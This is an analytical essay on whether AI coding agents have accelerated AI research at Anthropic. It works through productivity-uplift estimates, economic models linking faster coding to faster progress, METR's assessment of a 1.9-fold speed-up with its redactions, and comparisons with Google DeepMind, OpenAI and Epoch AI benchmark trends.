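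The factor of about twelve that staff have since reported informally is harder to interpret. Models did improve after March, but staff were not answering a fixed question, so they may also have started to count more of the small jobs that take almost no effort with AI. To do a forty-hour week's work twelve times as fast, someone would have to fit everything into three hours and twenty minutes, including meetings, reading, thinking and waiting for experiments. At four times as fast, they would have ten hours. A factor of twelve is plausible for people whose job was almost entirely coding, or who now do a very different mix of work, but much less plausible for a typical researcher doing the same job as before.

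### How large the uplift probably is

An uplift of two to three times seems the most reasonable estimate for Anthropic's technical staff in the spring of 2026. The trial's developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing the poll's median of four by 1.5 gives about 2.7. Kwa's estimate from code output is similar. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, since people who have used AI agents daily for a year may judge their gains better or worse than the trial's developers did in early 2025.

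The figure is probably lower for experienced developers elsewhere, who have less access to the newest models and fewer colleagues building tools around them. In METR's second trial, such developers worked only 4% to 22% faster with AI in late 2025, though the trial missed many of those who would have gained most. Uplift has probably risen since the spring, because models have improved and people have had more time to adapt their work to them. None of these studies measured it directly in the second half of 2026, the period that matters most for the claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

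### What a workable experiment would look like

A new trial would have to make working without AI tolerable. METR has suggested short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. The trial could also give everyone a fixed set of tasks, so that participants could not hold back the ones where AI helps most. But the experimenters would then be choosing the tasks, which might not resemble what a researcher does in a normal month.

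METR also suggests assigning AI use by person rather than by task, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would help when agents work side by side, because the experimenters could compare what each person finished in a fortnight without dividing the hours between tasks. Managers could rate the value of the finished work without knowing who had used AI. But people differ in ability much more than one person's tasks differ in difficulty, so the trial would need many participants, and those most attached to AI might still refuse to join.

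AI companies are in the best position to run such a trial, since they control their employees' tools and could require them to work without AI for two weeks. But the trial would overstate how much AI had added if employees were out of practice and slower without AI than they were in 2024. This might be true of some employees, as one at Anthropic said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

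A company could avoid this problem by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its researchers a few weeks before the rest. Nobody would have to write code by hand, so fewer people would object. The trial would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but a company that repeated it with every release could see whether the gains were growing.

Some methods do not require anyone to change how they work. METR examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff to see whether they could put an upper limit on the productivity gain. It also wants to survey the same workers repeatedly and run similar surveys inside AI companies, with more questions for managers, who may judge the value of the work more objectively than the people doing it. METR's survey respondents predicted that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027. Surveying them again at that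 time would show whether their forecasts match their later impressions, but only an experiment could show whether those impressions are right.

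## How faster researchers translate into faster progress

Only part of the gain from faster coding becomes faster research, and only part of that becomes faster AI progress. People who study AI progress have used economists' standard formulas for products that need several inputs to estimate how much of the gain remains after each step.

### From faster coding to researcher uplift

The simplest formula is Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share s of a researcher's time and AI makes coding g times as fast, the researcher uplift U is

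U = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

When half of the job is coding (s = 0.5), U cannot exceed 2, however large g becomes. This limit assumes that every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. But researchers write more code when coding takes less time. A researcher who can code five versions of an idea in an afternoon may test them all instead of spending days working out which is best. The extra code then replaces some of the thinking, and the uplift can exceed 2.

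The Cobb-Douglas formula allows for this by multiplying the inputs together, each raised to the power of its share:

Y = C^s × W^(1 − s)

Y is the amount of research done, C the amount of code and W the amount of other work, all relative to their levels before AI. ^ means "to the power of". If other work stays the same (W = 1) and people write M times as much code, the uplift is U = M^s.

In July 2026 Kwa applied this formula to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person. If coding takes half of working time, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. If coding took one third of working time, the uplift would be 2.

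The Cobb-Douglas formula also makes a particular assumption about how far code can stand in for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values they are like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1, and the general formula, known as CES (constant elasticity of substitution), is

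Y = (s × C^ρ + (1 − s) × W^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, two further equations follow:

U = (s × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − s))^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, the speed-up in coding itself. But since M is 8, Kwa could solve the equations for g and U at each value of σ:

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
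|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have all the code they can use. They would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so even a modest speed-up would lead them to write eight times as much.

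This cancellation is a coincidence, which arises because 8 is close to 7.4, the value of M near which it is almost exact. It becomes less exact as M grows. If Anthropic's staff wrote thirty times as much code, the same equations would give an uplift of about 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2.

Kwa's equations have no solution at σ = 0, where code output could at most double. The eightfold rise in code output is therefore evidence against that limit, as long as the extra code is useful. Kwa also thinks σ is unlikely to be below 0.5, because that would imply that Anthropic's researchers spend less than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could narrow the range further by measuring how its researchers now divide their time.

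The uplift could still be below 2 if much of the new code is worth less than the old. Correcting for wordiness with Kwa's middle estimate reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4, which gives an uplift of about 2.1, the square root of 4.4. AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, where mistakes matter more. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, which lowers the original uplift of 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. With both corrections, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

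Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's who worked on METR's 2025 trial, puts more weight on these problems. He suggested that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase could be closer to 2.5 times, which would make the uplift about 1.6. The equations also assume that researchers divide their time rationally, so they overstate the uplift if people write code because they enjoy it.

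Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code makes the estimate too low. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central figure of 2.5 is a reasonable compromise, but the calculation can't rule out an uplift somewhat below 2.

### From uplift to faster research

The next step is to add experiment compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses another Cobb-Douglas formula:

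R = L^0.55 × E^0.45

R is the speed-up in finding better methods, L is the researcher uplift and E is the change in experiment compute. The exponents add up to one, so researchers who worked twice as fast with twice the experiment compute would find better methods twice as fast. If experiment compute grows at its usual rate, E is 1. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research would require an uplift of 3.5.

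Doubling the pace of research does not double the pace of AI progress, because models also improve through larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better methods and one third to training compute. The progress speed-up, P, is therefore

P = (2/3) × R + 1/3

With Kwa's uplift, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress requires an R of 2.5, which takes an uplift of 5.3. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration refers to the pace at which capabilities improve, so 5.3 is more relevant to it than the lower figure of 3.5 that Kwa used for comparison.

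Other estimates of the required uplift are higher. As Greenblatt understands it, a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it at about 8. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If Anthropic meant the fourfold gain its staff had reported, the requirement would be about 40. Greenblatt doubted this. Under the formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast, and the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25 instead of 0.55 for progress only to double. Anthropic has not published the model behind its claim.

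### Working backwards from a doubling

After METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Cotra worked through the same steps in reverse. Cotra assumed that training compute had not caused the doubling, so better methods had to account for all of the extra progress. If methods and training compute normally each supply half of a year's progress, methods must contribute three times as much as usual to double the total while compute's contribution stays the same. If methods normally supply two thirds, they must contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

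Cotra then treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so that R = L^0.5 × E^0.5. If experiment compute stays on its usual path, the uplift must be the square of the speed-up in finding methods. Finding methods twice as fast requires an uplift of 4, and finding them three times as fast requires an uplift of 9.

The last adjustment accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI contributed much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. When the pace doubles, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, but the company does not hire any faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Since the faster pace had already lasted for months, Cotra raised the estimate to perhaps 10, while stressing that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

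The estimates for "a doubling" differ partly because they refer to different things:

| Calculation | What doubles | Exponent on labour | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, with Greenblatt's exponents | Pace of finding better methods | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Greenblatt | Overall progress | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| Cotra, at the start of the speed-up | Overall progress | 0.5 | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, after several months | Overall progress | 0.5 | about 10 |

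Including training compute raises the figure from 3.5 to 5.3. Changing the exponent from 0.55 to 0.5 raises it to about 6.3, and assuming that methods supply only half of normal progress raises it to 9. The rest of the increase comes from Cotra's allowance for harder ideas, which Greenblatt deliberately left out. Together these assumptions nearly triple the answer, though none of them is extreme.

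Working backwards also magnifies any error in the starting figure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a true progress speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused all of that speed-up, the uplift would be between about 2 and 12 under Greenblatt's formulas. Lifland and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, estimate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7, which would require an uplift of about 3.7.

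In the spring, the uplift for Anthropic's technical staff was most plausibly two to three, which would have made progress about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. For faster labour alone to double the pace of progress by the autumn, the uplift would have had to rise steeply in about six months. Anthropic's staff report such a rise, but only informally.

Extra chips could also close the gap. If experiment compute rises above its usual path by the same factor as the uplift, as Tadepalli suggests it would, Greenblatt's formula gives R = L, and an uplift of 2.5 is enough to double progress. Cotra's tenfold figure holds only if experiment compute has not grown unusually fast. Anyone who could see how many chips Anthropic set aside for experiments could check this, and would learn more from it than from another survey of staff.

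### When AI takes over whole tasks

The formulas so far treat AI as something that makes people faster. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Three things then determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. With a fixed research budget, the pace of progress rises by a factor of

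P = (m^(−b) × k × (1 − r(1 − a))/a + r(1 − k))^(−1/b)

Here a is the share of tasks that machines did initially, and k is their share of spending. People keep a fraction r of the tasks they used to do, and machines become m times as productive. θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks, with lower values meaning stronger bottlenecks, and enters through b = θ/(θ − 1). Jones often uses θ = −1, which gives b = 0.5 and corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

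Suppose machines account for a third of research spending, which is roughly their share across the American economy if all non-labour spending counts as machines. If they became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks people do, the maximum speed-up would rise to 4 times, and if it took over nine tenths, to 225 times. A tenfold speed-up is impossible in this example until AI does about half of what people now do. Once AI does 80% of it, machines ten times as productive as today's are enough for a tenfold speed-up.

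An AI that can do more kinds of research task is therefore usually worth more than one that does its current tasks very well. This fits what has happened in economics, where computers can do in a minute a calculation that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, yet the field does not advance thousands of times as fast.

The value of θ matters a great deal, and the evidence for it comes from outside AI companies. A 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. But the study looked at differences among researchers, and bottlenecks between people and machines could be weaker or stronger. Jones expects very capable AI to have an enormous effect in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and a modest effect in those that depend on experiments, such as drug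 development. AI research has features of both, since researchers write software but must run it on scarce chips to learn whether it works.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Researchers with more time to think can get more out of the same chips. They can catch a bug before it ruins a run, stop a failing experiment early or write code that runs faster. They may also find a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one, though small experiments can mislead. The disagreement is over how much computing power these steps can save.

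Many AI researchers doubt that extra research labour would speed up progress very much. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked researchers to imagine abundant AI labour and estimate how quickly the field would make ten years' worth of progress. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so extra labour would not produce an enormous speed-up.

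Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, argue that labour matters more than this answer suggests. They imagine a laboratory with the same total compute as a real one but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should also expect one with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The comparison is partly persuasive. A small staff might waste most of its chips on poor experiments, while a larger one already uses them well and has little left to gain. But it would be a coincidence if today's laboratories had just enough researchers for their chips, especially when the number of chips is growing so quickly.

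Attempts to settle the question with data have given opposite answers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to improve the best models, the elasticity fell to about zero. They had little data on research compute and wages, so neither result is firm. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which experiment compute is the only input to better methods, partly for simplicity. In that model, faster researchers would not speed up progress.

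This elasticity matters much more than the one in Kwa's calculation, because a researcher can move spare hours from coding to other work, but a company can't turn spare researcher time into chips. Suppose the elasticity between labour and compute were 0.5, with Greenblatt's exponents as the starting shares. Without extra chips, even infinitely fast researchers would then find better methods only 2.2 times as fast, short of the 2.5 needed to double overall progress. If Anthropic's progress did double, either labour and compute are better substitutes than this example assumes, or extra chips or some other cause contributed alongside AI labour.

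The exponents are uncertain even if the Cobb-Douglas form is right. Greenblatt considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the labour and compute exponents summing to 1. Doubling overall progress would require an uplift of 3.7 if the labour exponent is 0.7, and 21 if it is 0.3. Greenblatt also trusts the formula less for changes of more than about thirtyfold, which makes it a weak guide to a future in which AI does nearly all of the research.

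AI labour also needs chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, as a possible bottleneck. A company that uses thousands of agents for research may have fewer chips left for the experiments they propose, so L and E cannot always rise independently.

Better estimates would require changing one input while holding the other fixed. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to do this. An AI company could give some teams extra chips and others earlier access to a new model, then compare how much each team's methods improved at the same training compute. A few months of such results would probably be more informative about the exponents than the existing estimates, which rest largely on judgement.

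## METR's assessment of Anthropic: has progress doubled, and is AI the cause?

The claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled comes from an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026, the most detailed outside study so far of the pace of research at an AI company. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. The evidence it could publish supports the speed-up better than it supports AI as the cause.

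### What METR could and could not see

Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. METR held roughly fifteen interviews and looked at records of headcount, AI use and training compute. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it also received metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

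METR got more access than it had expected, Brinsa writes, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and never used them. It worked from scores that Anthropic supplied, so it might not have noticed a mistake in how the company tested its own models.

METR is funded by donations, and it used the free model access it got from Anthropic mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

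METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check from the study before METR had reached a conclusion.

### How the index works

METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

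expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. If *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores.

If a is 1, models one, two, three and four units above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The step from 95% to 98% therefore counts as much as the step from 50% to 73%. This lets the index show progress that a nearly solved benchmark would hide, but it also lets a few faulty questions shift a strong model's index score a lot. METR noted that this is a growing problem for AECI, because Anthropic's models are close to solving more and more of its benchmarks.

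Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130. Gemini 3 Pro, released 17 months later in November 2025, scores about 154, a gain of about 24 points, or 17 a year. The scores are also imprecise. The interval for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from about 130 to 139, which is about half a year of progress at that pace.

AECI is an internal index of the same kind, which Anthropic can also apply to models it has not released. To put these models on the same timeline as public ones, METR dated each from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees.

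METR then compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. In its simplest form, this means fitting two straight lines that meet at that date:

S = S₀ + b₁t before October 2025

S = S₀ + b₂t after October 2025

S is a model's score, S₀ is the score where the lines meet, and t is the number of years since October 2025 (negative for earlier models). The progress speed-up is b₂/b₁. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the later line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier line rose by about 15 points a year.

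### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's recent progress is 1.9 times as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would thus have made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card put the ratio at about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

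The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and about how difficulty is spread across the tasks in a benchmark. Suppose a model goes from solving 80% of the tasks to solving 90%. How much its ability has grown depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks are than the others. When METR varied its assumption about difficulty, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

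When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, which would support a figure closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so that including the others' models distorts the comparison, which would support keeping 1.9.

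Anthropic may instead have made one big jump and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue this, placing the jump at Mythos Preview. The newer internal models are evidence against it, because their scores kept climbing quickly afterwards. But there could also have been both a jump and a steeper slope. The blogger dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, it is 1.69 times the old one. These are rough fits to a few points with wide error bars, as dprkay acknowledges, but they show how progress could have sped up by well under a factor of two.

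The estimate also depends on how typical the earlier period was. METR warned that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, a rise of 29 points a year is only a 1.6-fold speed-up.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period, but they would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public data alone make some acceleration likely, but they fit a speed-up of 1.5 times about as well as a doubling. The difference matters for Anthropic's own safety thresholds, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had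 already crossed one.

### Why METR rules out training compute

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for each kind of training, wrote that it was confident the acceleration was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Anthropic uses more training compute for each generation of models, and that has been raising their scores all along. But training compute could make the line steeper only if it grew faster than before. If it tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it would add about the same number of points each year, and the line would stay straight.

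Training compute could still have contributed to a jump. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount to train one model, that model could be well above the old trend line without a lasting change in how fast the company's training compute grows. dprkay wonders whether METR's sentence rules this out or refers only to the slope.

METR's conclusion also doesn't cover experiment compute. A company can give its researchers many more chips for testing ideas while its main training runs grow at their usual rate. METR's conclusion is therefore compatible with Tadepalli's argument that extra experiment compute explains more than half of the acceleration.

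### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but says this is substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic makes an extra year of progress at the old pace every year, and AI would be responsible for 0.8 years of that. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same share implies that AI alone made it 1.24 times as fast.

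Some of the public evidence for AI's role comes from the interviews. One researcher told METR that coding up an idea once took a day or two, which put people off running some experiments. With AI's help, they now test many more ideas. Coding agents could plausibly speed up research this way, since they change which experiments get done as well as how long each one takes.

Other researchers gave different explanations. Of the eleven METR quotes, dprkay counts two who pointed to hiring, one who considered it the most important cause and one who put it in the top two. Another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed to the speedup. Hiring is a serious rival explanation because a fast-growing company can try more ideas even without better tools. METR saw the headcount data and still thought AI was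 the main cause, but readers can't repeat that comparison.

Staff's estimate that they work twelve times faster comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, where people voted with emoji reactions. Colleagues can see each other's votes in these polls, and people who are excited about AI may be more likely to take part. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon. If METR is right about the 80%, AI has sped up research substantially without fully automating it, mostly by helping people.

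Most of the case for a figure as high as 80% is not public. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is mainly responsible for the current pace. *EconoTimes' METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025 (2026)* reports that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. METR's guess deserves some weight because its staff saw the data and had not expected to find much acceleration, but people with the same access disagree.

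### Why late 2025 looks different

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025. The code figures support this. Anthropic's code output per person was then about 2.5 times its old level, and rose to eight times by the spring. Under Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas, a 2.5-fold rise in code gives a researcher uplift of about 1.6 and makes research only about 1.3 times as fast, so AI could hardly have doubled the pace of progress that early.

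Anthropic's statements also suggest that AI's effect grew during 2026. In April, according to Kwa, the company wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a doubling and mostly in engineering. By late September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

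On METR's account, something other than AI sped up progress in late 2025, and AI later became the main reason progress stayed fast. This is possible if the original cause faded as AI improved. But METR's main analysis fits a single line to the whole period since October 2025, so it can't show whether one cause replaced another.

The best-developed alternative explanation is that Anthropic benefited late from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score in the industry began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI and that Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. On this view, each company's pace roughly doubled once, rather than the pace of the best models overall doubling twice. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them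 with that year's speed-up.

This argument weakens one natural reason for crediting AI, that Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, apparently without much help from agents. But it does not show that AI contributes little at Anthropic now. A new training method could have started the speed-up, and AI could since have become good enough to sustain it, as METR believes. Data on how much each stage of training has improved might help distinguish these explanations, but the public version of METR's assessment does not give acceleration or attribution figures for each stage.

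In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI labour has greatly increased research effort at Anthropic, but thinks part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did when reinforcement learning took off. Each hour of research would then have produced larger gains, whether a person or an AI did the work.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR controlled its methods and conclusions but not the redactions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists three kinds of missing evidence in that table:

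- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods are adding to what Anthropic gets from its computing power
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

Estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful, because AI labour should speed up progress mainly by helping researchers find better methods. If these estimates had risen sharply in 2026 while hiring and experiment compute stayed on trend, there would be a strong case that AI was the cause. Without them, readers have to trust that the unpublished evidence supports METR's conclusions, and that METR had looked hard enough for bottlenecks when it reported finding none. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

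Readers can see the AECI chart, try other trend lines and test how much the result depends on a few models, as dprkay did. But they cannot check that Anthropic measured the underlying scores correctly, and METR could not check them by running the unreleased models itself either.

Three weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. Its solution was to let outside evaluators see such material and publish their conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, later said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

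This is a reasonable argument for hiding the details of a training method. It is a weaker argument for withholding a general explanation of why METR settled on 80%, since that might reveal little of use to a competitor. But even full publication might not show how much AI contributed, because Anthropic's own researchers see much more than outsiders and still disagree about it.

### How far the finding extends

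METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a program or a person can grade the result clearly. METR says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain, so it largely concedes this objection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a reason to take it seriously. Naam used index scores to predict the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time. His predictions were 33 times as long as the lengths OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times as long as those Google reports for its own. From June to October, the lengths at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks implied.

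The comparison is imperfect because it also covers other companies, and because staff may give stronger models vaguer and harder jobs, which would keep success rates down even as the models improve. But it suggests that when index scores grow twice as fast, the rate at which models become useful for real research may increase by much less. The faster growth in scores is still relevant to the engineering side of AI research, which includes many well-specified tasks, such as making code run faster.

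The coming share sale, which made Salvaggio suspicious, is another reason for caution. METR took no payment, but Anthropic influenced which evidence METR saw and which parts it could publish. However, a company trying to impress investors would have had little reason to describe the speed-up as modestly as Anthropic did in August.

A harder problem is that METR studied only one company. A company can speed up by adopting methods its competitors already use, even if the industry's best models aren't improving any faster. Anthropic's models are now the best or close to it, so catching up can't explain its pace for much longer. If coding agents are the main cause, other companies with similar agents should also be speeding up.

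## What Google DeepMind, OpenAI and public benchmarks show about the pace

Google also has coding agents, but by October 2026 its models were not improving noticeably faster than before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of turning ideas into better models, so AI could still have greatly sped up single steps. The company also found that AI was automating some of the work while people remained involved. A month later, OpenAI published figures that seem to show the opposite, with one measure of its models improving about seven times as fast as before.

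### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind tracks its models with an internal capability index. Scores rose at a nearly constant rate for two years, until the newest model, Argon, scored above that trend. The company attributes this to more computing power and organisational investment. That is plausible, but a single high score is weak evidence for any explanation, because a one-off investment and the start of a lasting speed-up would both put the newest model above the old trend.

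A recent doubling of pace would be hard to see on such a chart. The best score on Epoch AI's public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a laboratory moving at that pace doubled it, a model finished three months later would be only 3.5 points above the old line. That gap could easily be noise, because Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro is about seven points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4. After a year the gap would be 14 points and easy to see. If Google's index is about as precise, its steady line is good evidence that the company's pace did not double in late 2025, when Anthropic's seems to have changed, but weak evidence about the summer of 2026.

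Google also had few recent large models to plot. According to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 30 for Google's previous model above that class and 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Argon's score matched that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Argon wrote about 62,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Models often do better when they write out more reasoning before answering, so an index score partly reflects how much computing power goes into each answer.

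Agents made about 12% of Google's code changes on their own. The other 88%, which people steered or contributed to, ranges from changes that needed one short instruction to changes that an engineer largely rewrote. A change that used to take someone a day and now takes five minutes still counts in the 88%. The figure is good evidence that Google had not fully automated its coding, but AI could still have made its researchers much more productive.

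### The break of 2024

Public benchmarks show that AI progress can speed up sharply without much help from AI. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for changes of pace in four measures: its own capability index, METR's time horizon, an index based on several mathematics benchmarks, and another based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon so that a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line.

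Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data, Epoch tested the curves on their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to make sure that frequent releases did not look like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

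Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study does not establish whether progress moved to a new constant pace or was still speeding up.

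The date of the break depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September. The earlier date may partly be a product of the method, because a fit that doesn't allow a jump has to start the steeper line early to reach the higher scores. On both measures, the break came before Anthropic released Claude Code and before METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

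WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that laboratories have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But its data start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so they could fail to show a real change in pace. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The acceleration of 2024 may therefore have been much smaller for other skills.

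### Reinforcement learning from a small base

In 2024, laboratories did more reinforcement learning, their models began to write out their reasoning, and users gave them more computing power for each answer. The main alternative to the view that AI is speeding up its own development starts from the increase in reinforcement learning. It used to take up very little of the training compute, so companies could increase it extremely quickly for a while.

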